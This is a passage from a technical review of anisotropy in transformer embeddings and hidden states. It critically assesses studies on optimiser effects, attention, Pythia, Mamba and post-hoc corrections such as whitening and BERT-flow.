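Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained pairs of models that differed only in this respect, all with tied matrices. The smaller models had 125 to 760 million parameters and were trained on 5 to 20 billion tokens of web text, with three runs per setting. The larger ones had 1.3 and 2.6 billion parameters, with one run each. Each cell in the table gives the result for standard Adam first, then Coupled Adam. Accuracy is the average over seven language tests. Relative offset is the length of the mean vector divided by the average length of a token vector. Word similarity is the correlation between the cosines of word vectors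 and human ratings.

| Parameters, training tokens | Test loss | Accuracy | Partition score | Relative offset | Word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M, 20B | 3.03 → 2.97 | 0.346 → 0.350 | 0.10 → 0.83 | 0.82 → 0.03 | 0.05 → 0.57 |
| 760M, 5B | 2.85 → 2.86 | 0.360 → 0.357 | 0.43 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.01 | 0.14 → 0.55 |
| 760M, 20B | 2.68 → 2.65 | 0.385 → 0.392 | 0.28 → 0.94 | 0.73 → 0.01 | 0.03 → 0.58 |
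| 1.3B, 26B | 2.433 → 2.448 | 0.402 → 0.396 | 0.50 → 0.96 | 0.45 → 0.03 | 0.53 → 0.66 |
| 1.3B, 105B | 2.278 → 2.277 | 0.446 → 0.447 | 0.40 → 0.82 | 0.43 → 0.09 | 0.52 → 0.67 |
| 2.6B, 52B | 2.257 → 2.273 | 0.451 → 0.441 | 0.51 → 0.86 | 0.40 → 0.06 | 0.55 → 0.66 |
| 2.6B, 210B | 2.131 → 2.129 | 0.490 → 0.492 | 0.34 → 0.65 | 0.41 → 0.14 | 0.54 → 0.67 |

The offset shrinks by about two thirds in the last row and by more than three quarters in the others. This is strong evidence that Adam's second moment causes most of the offset. Word similarity also improves in every row, most in the small models.

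The effect on prediction is much weaker. Coupled Adam lowered the smaller models' loss in eight of nine settings, and by more when there was more data. The larger models did slightly worse with Coupled Adam when the amount of data was close to optimal for the computing budget. With four times as much data they did slightly better, but only by 0.001 to 0.002 in both loss and accuracy. The smaller models' accuracy often varied by more than that between repeated runs, and the larger models were run only once per setting, so their gain could easily be chance. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk conclude that the method improves performance on large enough datasets, but the results from their smaller models support this better than those from their larger ones.

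The runs with standard Adam also show that a model's predictions can improve while its word-similarity score falls. As the training data for the 125-million-parameter model grew from 5 to 20 billion tokens, its test loss improved from 3.14 to 3.03, but its relative offset rose from 0.67 to 0.82 and its word-similarity score fell from 0.15 to 0.05.

Two further experiments suggest that the partition score is a poor guide to performance here. In one, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk multiplied the shared second moment by powers of two, making all the steps for token vectors larger or smaller. The partition score ranged from 0.97 down to 0.01, yet the loss stayed between 2.97 and 2.99. Most of that range in the score probably reflects the vectors' length. At the lowest score, the mean was still only 6% as long as a typical vector, but the reported figures imply that typical vectors were more than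 20 long, compared with roughly 1 at the highest score.

In the other experiment, they trained the token vectors by gradient descent with momentum, using a learning rate several hundred times larger to make up for the missing second moment. These models had the best partition scores, 0.98 or 0.99, but a higher loss than Coupled Adam at every dataset size.

Removing the offset also left much of the unequal variance in place. In the 125-million-parameter model trained on 5 billion tokens, Coupled Adam raised the partition score to 0.94, but the smallest singular value of the embedding matrix was 4.8% of the largest. Because the mean was close to zero, the squares of the singular values are proportional to the variances along the corresponding directions. The widest direction therefore had over 400 times the variance of the narrowest. This ratio compares only the two extremes, so the variances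 in between could be fairly even, but the vectors were still not spread equally in all directions.

Some offset came back in the largest models with the longest training. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that this happens because the input and output embedding matrices are tied. A tied vector also receives gradients from its use at the input, and those gradients need not add up to zero.

### Centring during training

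A more direct way to remove the offset is to subtract the mean from every unembedding vector after each training step. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, tested this as a fix for rounding errors that can make training diverge. These errors matter late in training, when the scores that enter the softmax can grow very large. In one of their examples, one token has a score of 128.5 and ten others have 128, which gives the first a probability of 0.142. Rounding 128.5 to 128 lowers that probability to 0.091.

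If μ is the mean unembedding vector and h is the hidden state, the average score over the vocabulary is μ·h. A long mean vector that points in the same direction as the hidden states, or in the opposite direction, makes all the scores large at once. Centring subtracts μ from every unembedding vector, which makes the average score exactly 0. In exact arithmetic, subtracting the same vector from all the unembedding vectors doesn't change the probabilities, the loss or the gradients.

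Stollenwerk and colleagues trained 420 models of 16 to 221 million parameters, with tied and untied matrices and at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. They compared centring, and a penalty on the squared length of the mean, with an unmodified model and three existing remedies:

- weight decay,
- z-loss, which penalises a large softmax denominator, and
- soft-capping, which squeezes the scores into a fixed range.

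Stollenwerk and colleagues mainly measured how far the loss rises above its best value, averaged across the seven learning rates. For the largest untied models, the rise was 0.412 with no remedy, 0.253 with weight decay, 0.109 with z-loss and 0.073 with soft-capping. Their own two methods, centring and the penalty on the mean, gave 0.061 and 0.056. They caution against reading much into small differences, because divergence is partly random, and they rank their methods level with soft-capping. The unmodified models diverged only at the higher learning rates. The evidence that the behaviour of small models at high learning rates predicts that of large ones comes from earlier work.

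This is a real but narrow harm from anisotropy. The offset causes trouble because computers store numbers with limited precision. The experiments provide no evidence that it leaves the model with less room to distinguish words.

If subtracting the mean from the unembedding vectors does not change the predictions, the absence of an output offset cannot by itself explain why Coupled Adam raises or lowers the loss. More likely causes are that Coupled Adam changes the relative step sizes for rare and common tokens, and that it shifts the input embeddings, which are tied to the unembedding vectors, and so changes what the network receives. Rounding could also contribute.

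The two papers show that a transformer can have hardly any offset in its token vectors with the same architecture and loss, so this part of anisotropy is not inherent to transformers. The fix takes one average or one subtraction per step. Removing the offset greatly improves cosine comparisons of word vectors and helps keep training stable at high learning rates, but its benefit for predicting text is small and inconsistent.

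### Frequency and the directions that training strengthens

Bernas and colleagues also start from token frequency, but their theory is about the other kind of anisotropy, unequal variance. They picture language as a thin curved sheet inside the much larger space of possible vectors. They argue that training keeps common tokens close to their usual places on the sheet, and that gradients then mostly point along the sheet instead of away from it.

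The derivation is local and considers a point on the sheet and a nearby vector at a small distance t. The displacement between them has a tangent part, which runs along the flat surface touching the sheet at that point, and a normal part at right angles to it, caused by the curvature. The tangent part is proportional to t and the normal part to t². On a circle of radius 1, for example, a step of 0.1 along the tangent goes with a drop of about 0.005 from the tangent line, and halving the step cuts the drop to a quarter.

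The gradient for the weights of a linear layer is the average product of an error signal and the layer's input. Bernas and colleagues therefore bound its tangent part by a multiple of t and its normal part by a multiple of t². They conclude that for tokens close to their centre, training mainly changes how the weights respond to tangent directions. Later layers then depend more on those directions, which strengthens the next gradients along them.

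The conclusion is plausible, but it does not strictly follow from the bounds, because both are upper limits and the tangent part could fall well below its limit. The argument also assumes that the vectors lie near a sheet with fewer dimensions than the space around it. It can explain how training exaggerates an uneven spread, but not where the unevenness first comes from. Bernas and colleagues restrict the argument to small distances and early training.

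To test the claim about common tokens, they followed each token's input vector through the saved checkpoints of a training run, leaving out the initial phase. They then correlated the vector's average distance from its own mean position with the logarithm of the token's frequency. The correlation was about −0.5 in four Pythia models and two SmolLM2 models, so common tokens tended to stay closer to their mean positions. In EuroBERT, a multilingual model that learns to fill in masked words, it was about −0.2 for the 210-million-parameter version and +0.1 for the 610-million-parameter version.

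Bernas and colleagues treat EuroBERT as a weaker case of the same effect, because the smallest and largest distances in the larger version still shift mildly in the expected direction. They suggest that frequency has less influence because EuroBERT masks half the tokens during training, or because it samples languages in a balanced way. Either could be right, but a correlation of +0.1 is more naturally read as a failure to find the effect in EuroBERT.

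Adam may also explain part of the pattern in Pythia and SmolLM2. It enlarges the steps of rare tokens relative to their gradients, which would move their vectors further even if the sheet played no role. The theory starts from the claim that common tokens have shorter vectors, for which Bernas and colleagues cite earlier findings, but this also seems to depend on the optimiser. In the experiments of Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, the correlation between vector length and token frequency was between −0.41 and −0.66 under standard Adam. Under Coupled Adam, common tokens had the longer vectors, with correlations between +0.69 and +0.87.

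The second test covered ten models. Bernas and colleagues approximated the tangent directions by the few directions along which hidden states from the first 30% of training varied most. They then compared the squared gradient per dimension along these directions with that along an equal number of directions at right angles to them. Early in training, it was often at least ten times as large along the approximate tangent directions. The gap usually narrowed later. At the input to EuroBERT-610m's last layer, for example, the ratio fell from 20.6 to 1.6.

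Much of this result is nearly automatic, because the gradient contains the layer's input as a factor. The gradient tends to be large along directions where the input varies a lot, and the chosen directions are those where it varies most. So a ratio well above 1 is likely whether or not there is a curved sheet.

Bernas and colleagues also removed the chosen directions from the gradient and measured the isotropy of the remainder with IsoScore\*. This usually made the gradient more isotropic, and by more than removing the comparison directions did. There were exceptions late in training, including the last layer of Pythia-160m, where the gradient became about 2.5% less isotropic. Removing the widest directions from any unevenly spread set of vectors would usually make it more isotropic, so the test is better evidence that a few directions dominate the gradients than of why they do.

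Token frequency cannot be the whole cause of anisotropy. *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023) reports that the byte- and character-level models ByT5 and CANINE-c seem to be even more anisotropic than models with ordinary vocabularies.

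## Whether self-attention itself produces anisotropy

Byte-level models choose among a few hundred symbols instead of tens of thousands of tokens, so the treatment of rare words is a poor explanation for their anisotropy. Godey and colleagues look to self-attention instead. They argue that training favours attention focused on a few tokens, and that this focus is easier to reach when the vectors drift in a shared direction.

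### Queries, keys and attention scores

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. In BERT, each head computes three shorter vectors from a token's hidden state x, called the query, the key and the value:

q = W_Q x + b_Q,  k = W_K x + b_K,  v = W_V x + b_V.

The matrices W and the biases b are learned, and each of the three vectors has 64 coordinates. To update token i, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token j and divides it by √64 to get an attention score. Softmax turns the scores for token i into weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of all the values. Attention is sharp if a few tokens get nearly all the weight, and spread out if many tokens get similar weights.

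### Anisotropy in text, speech and images

Godey and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between hidden states in each layer of models that take different types of input. On Wikipedia text, they tested four models that build their vectors from characters or bytes: CharacterBERT, CANINE, MANTa-LM and ByT5. All four had a clearly positive average in at least one layer, and the average was extremely high in ByT5's decoder, the half that produces text.

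The three speech models, wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper, had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.2 in every layer. If 768-dimensional vectors were isotropic, only about one pair in forty would have a cosine similarity above 0.07.

Results for image transformers were mixed. BEiT and DeiT were anisotropic in some layers, but MiT looked isotropic and ViT had a low average throughout. Convolutional networks, an older design that combines neighbouring patches of an image with fixed filters, were mostly isotropic. The exception was ResNet-50, which became more isotropic with depth. Some of these networks use batch normalisation, which subtracts the mean and so removes any offset, but ConvNeXt was isotropic without it.

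CvT weakens this contrast as evidence that self-attention produces anisotropy. It is one of the five networks in the convolutional group, but it is a vision transformer with convolutions added. It uses self-attention and was still isotropic. Together with MiT, it shows that a trained network can use self-attention without a high average cosine.

Godey and colleagues also concluded that anisotropy does not always occur with drift. For each model, they correlated the average cosine of its layers with the length of the layers' mean vectors, and found no significant correlation for GPT-2, HuBERT, CANINE-c and several others. This test is hard to interpret because a high average cosine always means that the vectors share a direction, while the length of the mean vector also depends on scale. If one layer doubles the length of every vector, the length of its mean vector doubles too, but its average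 cosine stays the same. Differences in scale between layers can therefore hide a connection between anisotropy and drift. The 2023 version of the study, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?*, interpreted the image results the opposite way, with drift accounting for anisotropy in some convolutional networks but not in transformers.

### What an offset does to attention

To see how drift affects attention, Godey and colleagues fed 16 sequences of 512 random token vectors to a single untrained transformer block with BERT's initial weights. They added the same vector b, pointing in a random direction, to every token and increased b's length. As b grew, queries and keys became longer, attention scores moved away from zero and attention became sharper, though the effect was slight while b was short.

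The reason is visible if each query and key is split into a mean and a deviation from it, so that q_i = q̄ + a_i and k_j = k̄ + c_j. Their dot product then has four parts:

q_i·k_j = q̄·k̄ + a_i·k̄ + q̄·c_j + a_i·c_j.

A shared drift enlarges dot products through the first part, which is large in magnitude when the mean query and mean key are both long and lie along the same axis. The first part is positive if the two means point in the same direction and negative if they point in opposite directions.

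Larger dot products do not by themselves make attention sharper, though. Softmax depends only on the differences between the scores of one query, and the first two parts are the same for every key, so the mean key has no effect on the weights. For example, two keys with scores of 2 and 1 get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and so do two keys with scores of 12 and 11.

Only the q̄·c_j part of the drift can sharpen attention. It grows with the length of the mean query and with the spread of the keys along the mean query's direction. It is the same for every token i, so it makes all tokens attend more to the same few keys.

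In the untrained block, the added vector lengthens the mean query but leaves the differences between keys unchanged. The term q̄·c_j therefore grows in proportion to b, which sharpens attention. This result depends on BERT's layout, where attention works directly on the block's input. Most recent models first rescale every vector to a fixed length. A long added vector then takes up most of that length, which makes the tokens and their keys more alike. The same experiment on such a block with random weights should make attention flatter.

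### Queries and keys during training

Godey and colleagues then studied a trained model from MultiBERT, a family of BERT models with checkpoints saved during training. They tracked its queries and keys across checkpoints on 128 samples of Wikipedia text. In almost every head, the mean query and the mean key came to lie along a common axis, generally pointing in the same direction in the first layers and in opposite directions in the last ones. In one head, they began to drift in opposite directions only after 8% of training. Two random directions in 64 dimensions have a cosine between −0.25 and 0.25 about 95% of the time, so chance cannot account for the pattern. The same pattern appeared in MultiBERT models trained from other random starting points.

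Over the same period, the dot products between the two means grew in size and attention became sharper in all layers. Godey and colleagues conclude that the drift allows sharper attention. The algebra above weakens this conclusion, because the dot product of the two means cancels in the softmax whatever its size or sign. The drift of the queries could still sharpen attention if the keys spread out along the same axis, but the growing dot product does not show that they do.

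Anisotropic queries also don't imply anisotropic hidden states. The mean query is W_Q x̄ + b_Q, where x̄ is the mean hidden state, so a head can give its queries a large mean through the bias b_Q alone, even if the hidden states are centred on the origin. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that they did not prove that sharp attention requires anisotropic queries and keys, and they describe their evidence as correlational. The case that sharp attention also requires anisotropic hidden states is even weaker.

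### Which part of an untrained transformer creates the shared direction

At every offset size, the untrained block's output had a slightly higher average cosine than its input. But a transformer block contains both an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately, so this does not show whether attention caused the increase.

Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, tested the effects of attention and feed-forward layers separately. They built untrained 12-layer networks in the style of GPT-2, passed 2,000 sequences of random vectors through them and compared the last token's final vector across sequences. The average cosine similarity was 0.46 in the full network, 0.25 with only feed-forward layers and 0.0001 with only attention layers. Attention alone did not create a common direction, but it strengthened the one created by the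 feed-forward layers.

The feed-forward layers create anisotropy because, between two matrix multiplications, they apply a function to each coordinate that treats positive and negative numbers differently. ReLU, the simplest such function, keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The results are never negative, so they share a direction, which the second matrix carries into the output. One such layer, without normalisation or a skip connection (a path that adds a layer's input to its output), raises the expected cosine between two unrelated random inputs from 0 to 1/π, about 0.32. With tanh, which treats positive and negative numbers symmetrically, the expected cosine stays at 0.

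Attention amplifies this because it averages. Suppose the shared part makes up 1/π of each vector's squared length, and a head averages T tokens with equal weights. The shared part survives unchanged, but the individual parts mostly cancel, and their squared length falls by a factor of T. The cosine between the averages of two different sequences is then

(1/π) / (1/π + (1 − 1/π)/T) = T / (T + π − 1).

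For 128 tokens this is 0.98, which matches the simulation by Li and colleagues. The effect is much smaller in the full network, partly because skip connections preserve differences between tokens.

Newer designs may start out with much less of this bias. Li and colleagues linked the shared direction to a strong tendency of untrained networks to predict particular next tokens. In a small GPT-2-style network, the most frequently predicted token was the top prediction for 2.6% to 6.75% of random inputs, compared with at most 0.09% in a LLaMA-style network of the same size. This is probably because LLaMA's feed-forward layers multiply the lopsided function by a second quantity that is positive or negative equally often before training.

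Attention by itself makes tokens of the same text more similar. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) calculates that untrained attention raises this similarity at every layer, while feed-forward layers lower it slightly. The findings of Li and colleagues appear to be the reverse because they compared tokens from different texts. Attention averages over one text, which makes its tokens alike without making them resemble those of another text. Most of the pairs used by Godey and colleagues also came from different texts, since they drew them from a whole collection.

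Theory also suggests that spread-out attention, rather than sharp attention, makes tokens alike before training. According to *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025), small initial weights make a head output nearly the average of all tokens at each position, which pushes the cosine similarity between tokens towards 1. The proposed link between sharp attention and anisotropy could therefore apply at most to anisotropy that training adds.

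### Whether sharp attention needs distorted vectors

The best test of that link comes from research on attention sinks, tokens that draw a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. The first token of a text is a typical example. In many models, the same token has "massive activations", a few coordinates that are thousands of times larger than normal. If sharp attention required a distorted geometry, removing these activations should weaken the sinks or harm the model.

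In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained LLaMA-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and varied the normalisation. The standard model had a largest activation of 3,818 and a sink ratio, which measures how common sinks are, of 46%. Adding a normalisation after each block cut the largest activation to 520 but left the sink ratio almost unchanged at 45%. Also normalising queries and keys cut the largest activation to 92 and the sink ratio to 42%. Replacing normalisation with a function that squashes each coordinate separately gave a largest activation of 153 and a sink ratio of 61%. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 10.1 for the standard model and between 9.8 and 10.0 for the others.

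A model can thus focus attention strongly on one token without enormous coordinates, and predict text at least as well as one that has them. In the standard design, the feed-forward layers write most of these large values and attention uses them, so blaming attention alone would be misleading. But Sun and colleagues did not measure average cosine similarity, and their altered models could still have a mean offset.

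### The Pythia counterexample

Machina and Mercer looked for transformers that are not anisotropic and found them among the Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters. The unembedding matrices of these models have partition scores between 0.73 and 0.82, while the highest score in earlier work was 0.52. Partition scores depend on vector length as well as direction, but the hidden states support the same conclusion. Their average cosine at the end of Pythia-6.9B is 0.14, an angle of about 82 degrees. This is about as low as Timkey and van Schijndel reported for word2vec.

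Machina and Mercer's evidence is unusually broad. They used 425 million sentences from Pythia's own training data, including rare words, which many earlier studies left out. However, they tested the 6.9-billion-parameter model only on the four smallest sources of that text.

But the low value applies only to the end of the network. The average cosine is high in the middle layers of Pythia-1.4B and especially Pythia-6.9B, then drops sharply in the last layer and the final normalisation. In the two smallest models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, it is low in the middle layers and jumps at the end.

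The two papers therefore conflict less than they appear to. Godey and colleagues count a model as anisotropic if at least some of its layers have a high average cosine, and Pythia-6.9B qualifies. Machina and Mercer show that a transformer can still produce nearly isotropic vectors in the final layer, where it makes its predictions. The large Pythia models are more isotropic than the small ones in the final layer but less isotropic in the middle layers, so a study's ranking of them depends on which layers it measures.

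### Why the large Pythia models end up isotropic

Machina and Mercer suspect that the main reason for Pythia's isotropy is that its input embedding and unembedding matrices are untied. Tying the matrices exposes the input vectors to the prediction loss and the side effects of rare tokens and the optimiser. Pythia's input embeddings are nearly isotropic at every model size. The tied models in the comparison, OPT-6.7B and Falcon-7B, have less isotropic unembedding matrices.

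Untying the matrices is clearly not enough, though. The two smallest Pythia models are also untied, yet they are among the most anisotropic models in the study. GPT-NeoX-20B is untied and has nearly the same architecture and training data as Pythia. It comes second, but it scores clearly lower than the large Pythia models. The less isotropic LLM360 model is untied too.

The second suggestion concerns the final layer normalisation. A long bias vector there shifts all hidden states in one direction. The large Pythia models have a short bias vector, and their final normalisation lowers the average cosine. The bias stayed short throughout training in the 410-million and 6.9-billion-parameter models. In the 70-million-parameter model, whose task performance fell late in training, the bias and gain both grew as isotropy declined.

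This describes how the last step keeps the vectors spread out, but not why training produces a short bias in only some models. Machina and Mercer make no causal claim here and say an experiment that changes one feature at a time is still needed.

### Networks without attention

If attention were the only source of anisotropy, models without it should be free of it. ELMo, the recurrent network in Ethayarajh's study, already contradicts this. More recent evidence comes from Mamba, which updates its running state after every token:

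new state = A × old state + B × input.

*Lost in State Space* reports an average cosine of 0.9999 between Mamba-130M's raw states after ten unrelated sentences. The first eight coordinates of the states differed only in about the fourth decimal place. A small classifier trained on such states to recognise grammatical sentences gave the same answer for all 1,043 test sentences. The paper hypothesises that the transition matrix A makes the state decay slowly while the input matrix B maps every input to a similar direction, so a common component builds up. This hypothesis has not been tested directly.

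The exact figures need caution because the paper reports very different values for the same kind of vector. The ten-sentence comparison gives an average of 0.453 for Mamba's ordinary output vectors, averaged over each sentence, but a table gives 0.9966. The table uses sentence pairs from a similarity test, and many of the pairs are related in meaning, which could explain part of the gap. For the raw state, the table gives 0.9992 and the ten-sentence comparison gives 0.9999. All of these numbers come from one small model. Even so, they show that a severe mean offset can arise without self-attention.

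Measurements of variance give the opposite result for Mamba. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, compared Mamba with transformers of similar size on about 500,000 tokens of educational web text. They examined the hidden states passed between layers, not the running state inside each layer. Mamba's variance was spread over many directions, while in Pythia-1.4B and Falcon-7B a single direction accounted for a large share of it. Pythia is therefore anisotropic by this measure, although the other study found it isotropic. Mamba also had a higher effective rank than the transformers except in the final layers.

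Their most informative case is Jamba2, which alternates between attention and Mamba layers. After each attention layer, the share of variance along the top direction rose and the effective rank fell. The following Mamba layers gradually reversed both changes. The paper's text also reports that IsoScore rose after attention layers, but this is probably a slip, since a higher IsoScore would mean more isotropy and contradict the paper's argument. Comparing layers within one trained model gives better evidence about attention than comparing separate models. However, these results concern unequal variance, not the average cosine that Godey and colleagues measured.

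A tiny fraction of tokens could produce much of this pattern. The sample came from 1,500 texts, so about one token in 330 was the first in its text. If those tokens had one coordinate at 1,000 and all others had it near zero, that coordinate's variance would be about 3,000. By comparison, if each of Pythia-1.4B's 2,048 coordinates had a variance of 1, the total variance would be 2,048. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) supports this explanation. In six models, massive activations on the first token were the main cause of both attention sinks and the drop in effective dimensions in the middle layers.

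Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026), in *Isotropy Cliffs*, got a different profile by measuring only the last token of each multiple-choice question in five Qwen, Llama and Mistral models. IsoScore rose to a peak in the middle layers and then fell sharply. In Qwen3-8B, for example, it fell between layers 23 and 24. The middle layers can therefore look like the most compressed or the most isotropic part of a network, depending on whether the sample includes first tokens.

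The uneven variance also seems largely unrelated to how much content the hidden states hold. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz trained simple classifiers to read facts, such as a person's occupation, from the hidden states. Removing the directions with the most variance reduced accuracy by similar amounts in Mamba and in the transformers. Compressing the hidden states to the same number of dimensions changed both designs' predictions about equally, except in Mamba's last layer.

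### Recent models before any attention

Models differ greatly in anisotropy even before the first attention layer. *Kronecker Embeddings* reported the length of the mean vector and the average cosine for the input embedding matrices of six recent models. The last column of the table is the square root of the average cosine, which approximates the length of the mean unit vector.

| Model | Length of mean vector | Average cosine | Length of mean unit vector |
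|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.99 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 2.18 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

GPT-OSS-120B is considered an extreme case because of the first column. The factor of 60 is relative to Llama-3.2-1B. Relative to SmolLM2-135M, which that comparison leaves out, the factor is 10. More importantly, the length of the mean depends on how long the vectors are. By average cosine, GPT-OSS-120B is only fourth of the six models, and SmolLM2-135M is by far the most anisotropic.

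DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B have the lowest average cosines at the input, and both are untied. That fits the idea that the prediction loss causes much of the offset, since an untied input table plays no direct part in the softmax. But the hidden states that Holmström and colleagues measured, several of them in models from the same families, all had a very high average cosine. The layers between the input and those hidden states must add most of that offset.

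### The sense in which anisotropy is inherent

Self-attention does not force a model's vectors to share a direction. MiT and CvT use it and have a low average cosine similarity, as does Pythia-6.9B in its final layer. Self-attention is not necessary for anisotropy either, given the results for ELMo and Mamba's running state. The claim in the title of Godey and colleagues' paper is therefore wrong if "inherent" means that self-attention always produces anisotropy or that only self-attention does.

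There is good evidence for the weaker claim that anisotropy is the usual result of the standard transformer design. Attention averages over tokens, which strengthens any direction they already share, and standard training leaves a high average cosine in at least some layers of most transformer language models. Designers can reduce anisotropy, at least at the output. It is still unknown whether attention benefits from a shared direction in the hidden states. To find out, someone would have to train a model with a low average cosine in every layer and check whether its attention is as sharp and its predictions as good as a standard model's.

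## Correcting the vectors of a finished model

The strongest evidence that anisotropy does harm comes from experiments that correct a trained model's vectors without changing its weights. Researchers make the vectors more isotropic and check whether their cosines then match human judgement more closely. They usually do, often by a wide margin.

Most of these experiments use semantic textual similarity (STS) tests, in which people have rated pairs of sentences from 0 (unrelated) to 5 (equivalent). The model's score is 100 times the correlation between these ratings and the cosines between its vectors for the two sentences in each pair. A sentence vector is usually the average of the sentence's token vectors.

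### Removing the mean and the widest directions

Mu and Viswanath designed their correction for static word vectors. It has three steps:

1. Subtract the mean vector from every word vector.
2. Find the principal components of the centred vectors, which are the directions along which they vary most.
3. Delete each vector's component along the first D of these directions.

As a rule of thumb, D, the number of directions to delete, is about a hundredth of the number of dimensions. Mu and Viswanath deleted the three widest directions from word2vec and the two widest from GloVe, which both have 300 dimensions. Ordinary compression drops the narrowest directions instead.

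GloVe's average STS score rose from 49.2 to 56.8, but word2vec's rose only from 60.9 to 61.5. Mu and Viswanath describe the improvement on single-word tests as consistent across all seven datasets, although GloVe's score on one of them, RG65, fell from 77.0 to 74.4.

Mu and Viswanath found that a word's position along the top two directions, those in which word vectors vary most, depends heavily on how common the word is. *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) reasons that frequency is arguably unrelated to meaning, so deleting the directions that encode it should improve the measured similarities between words. Bihani and Rayz also found frequency encoded in the top two directions of BERT's and XLNet's hidden states, but not clearly in those of GPT-2 or ELECTRA, so this reasoning may not apply to every model.

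### Mapping the vectors to a Gaussian

*On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) starts from the finding that, without fine-tuning, BERT's sentence vectors did worse on STS than averaged GloVe vectors, which come from a much simpler model.

Li, Zhou and colleagues blamed word frequency. In BERT's embedding matrix, the vectors of the 100 most common words have an average length of 0.95, while those of words outside the 5,000 most common average 1.45 and lie further from their nearest neighbours. They argued that sentence vectors can therefore land in sparse regions, or "holes", where meaning is poorly defined. This evidence is indirect because it comes from the embedding matrix, whereas sentence vectors are averages of hidden states.

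Their remedy, BERT-flow, uses a normalising flow, a neural network that can also run in reverse. The flow f learns to turn random vectors from a standard Gaussian, which is perfectly isotropic, into BERT's sentence vectors. If u is a sentence vector and p is the Gaussian density, training maximises the average of

log p(f⁻¹(u)) + log |det ∂f⁻¹/∂u|.

The first term is largest when the reversed flow sends sentence vectors close to the origin. The second term falls when the reversed flow squeezes the space, which keeps the flow from sending every sentence to the same point. Training doesn't change BERT's weights, and afterwards the cosine comparison uses f⁻¹(u) instead of u.

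Each layer of the flow splits a vector into two parts, leaves the first unchanged and adds to the second a quantity computed from the first. The flow is reversible because anyone who has the output can recompute that quantity and subtract it.

### Whitening

Su, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval*, replaced the neural network with a short calculation:

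1. Compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the sentence vectors.
2. Factor the covariance matrix as Σ = UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are the principal directions and the diagonal matrix Λ contains their variances.
3. Replace each vector x, written as a row, by (x − μ)UΛ^(−1/2).
4. If shorter vectors are wanted, keep only the first k coordinates.

Whitening gives every direction the same influence when vectors are compared. If two centred vectors have coordinates a_i and b_i along direction i, and λ_i is the variance in that direction, whitening changes their dot product from the sum of a_i b_i to the sum of a_i b_i / λ_i. For example, suppose the variances are 100 and 1 and the vectors are (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine is 0.98 because the first coordinate dominates. Whitening turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of 0.

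Su and colleagues justify this by arguing that the cosine formula only works for vectors in a "standard orthogonal basis", and that isotropy is a sign of such a basis. They call this a heuristic hypothesis, and it is weak because the formula gives a valid angle for any two lists of numbers. Only a comparison with human ratings can show whether that angle reflects meaning.

The table compares both methods on the small version of BERT. Each correction was fitted either to the test's own sentences, without their ratings, or to about a million separate sentence pairs for natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The last column averages the published scores for all seven tests, including STS-B and SICK-R.

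| Sentence vectors | STS-B | SICK-R | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 47.3 | 58.2 | 56.2 |
| First and last layers averaged | 59.0 | 63.8 | 63.7 |
| … with flow fitted to NLI | 58.6 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| … with flow fitted to the test sentences | 70.7 | 63.1 | 69.6 |
| … with whitening fitted to NLI | 68.2 | 63.6 | 67.6 |
| … with whitening fitted to the test sentences | 71.3 | 60.6 | 69.2 |
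| … the same, keeping 256 of 768 dimensions | 71.4 | 62.2 | 69.9 |

Both corrections add about 6 points on average when fitted to the test sentences, and whitening takes much less effort than the flow. Whitening fitted this way does lower the SICK-R score by 3 points. The gains are smaller when the corrections are fitted to NLI sentences, which is more realistic for anyone who cannot collect their sentences in advance.

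The choice of layers matters even more than the correction. Averaging two layers instead of using only the last adds 7.5 points. Li, Zhou and colleagues say these are the last two layers, but Su and colleagues found that the accompanying code uses the first and the last.

*WhiteningBERT* (2021) supports the basic result, reporting consistent gains from whitening across four pretrained models and seven datasets. Whitening is still in use. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) applies it when choosing training examples for language models.

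These results show a problem with comparing vectors by cosine similarity, not a gap in what the model has encoded. The flow and full whitening are both reversible, so they neither add nor remove information about the sentences. The raw vectors therefore already contained everything needed for the higher score, but cosine similarity did not reflect it. A trained network that receives the raw vectors can learn to make such adjustments. In a preliminary experiment with static word vectors, Mu and Viswanath found that neural classifiers effectively learn to subtract the mean.

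### Training the model to produce comparable vectors

The alternative is to change the weights so that the model's vectors suit cosine comparison from the start. Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, did this with contrastive learning, which pulls the vectors of matching sentences together and pushes those of other sentences apart. For sentence i in a batch, with vector h_i and a matching vector h_i⁺, the loss is

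−log [ exp(cos(h_i, h_i⁺)/τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(h_i, h_j⁺)/τ) ].

The sum runs over all sentences in the batch. The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how strongly differences between cosines affect the loss.

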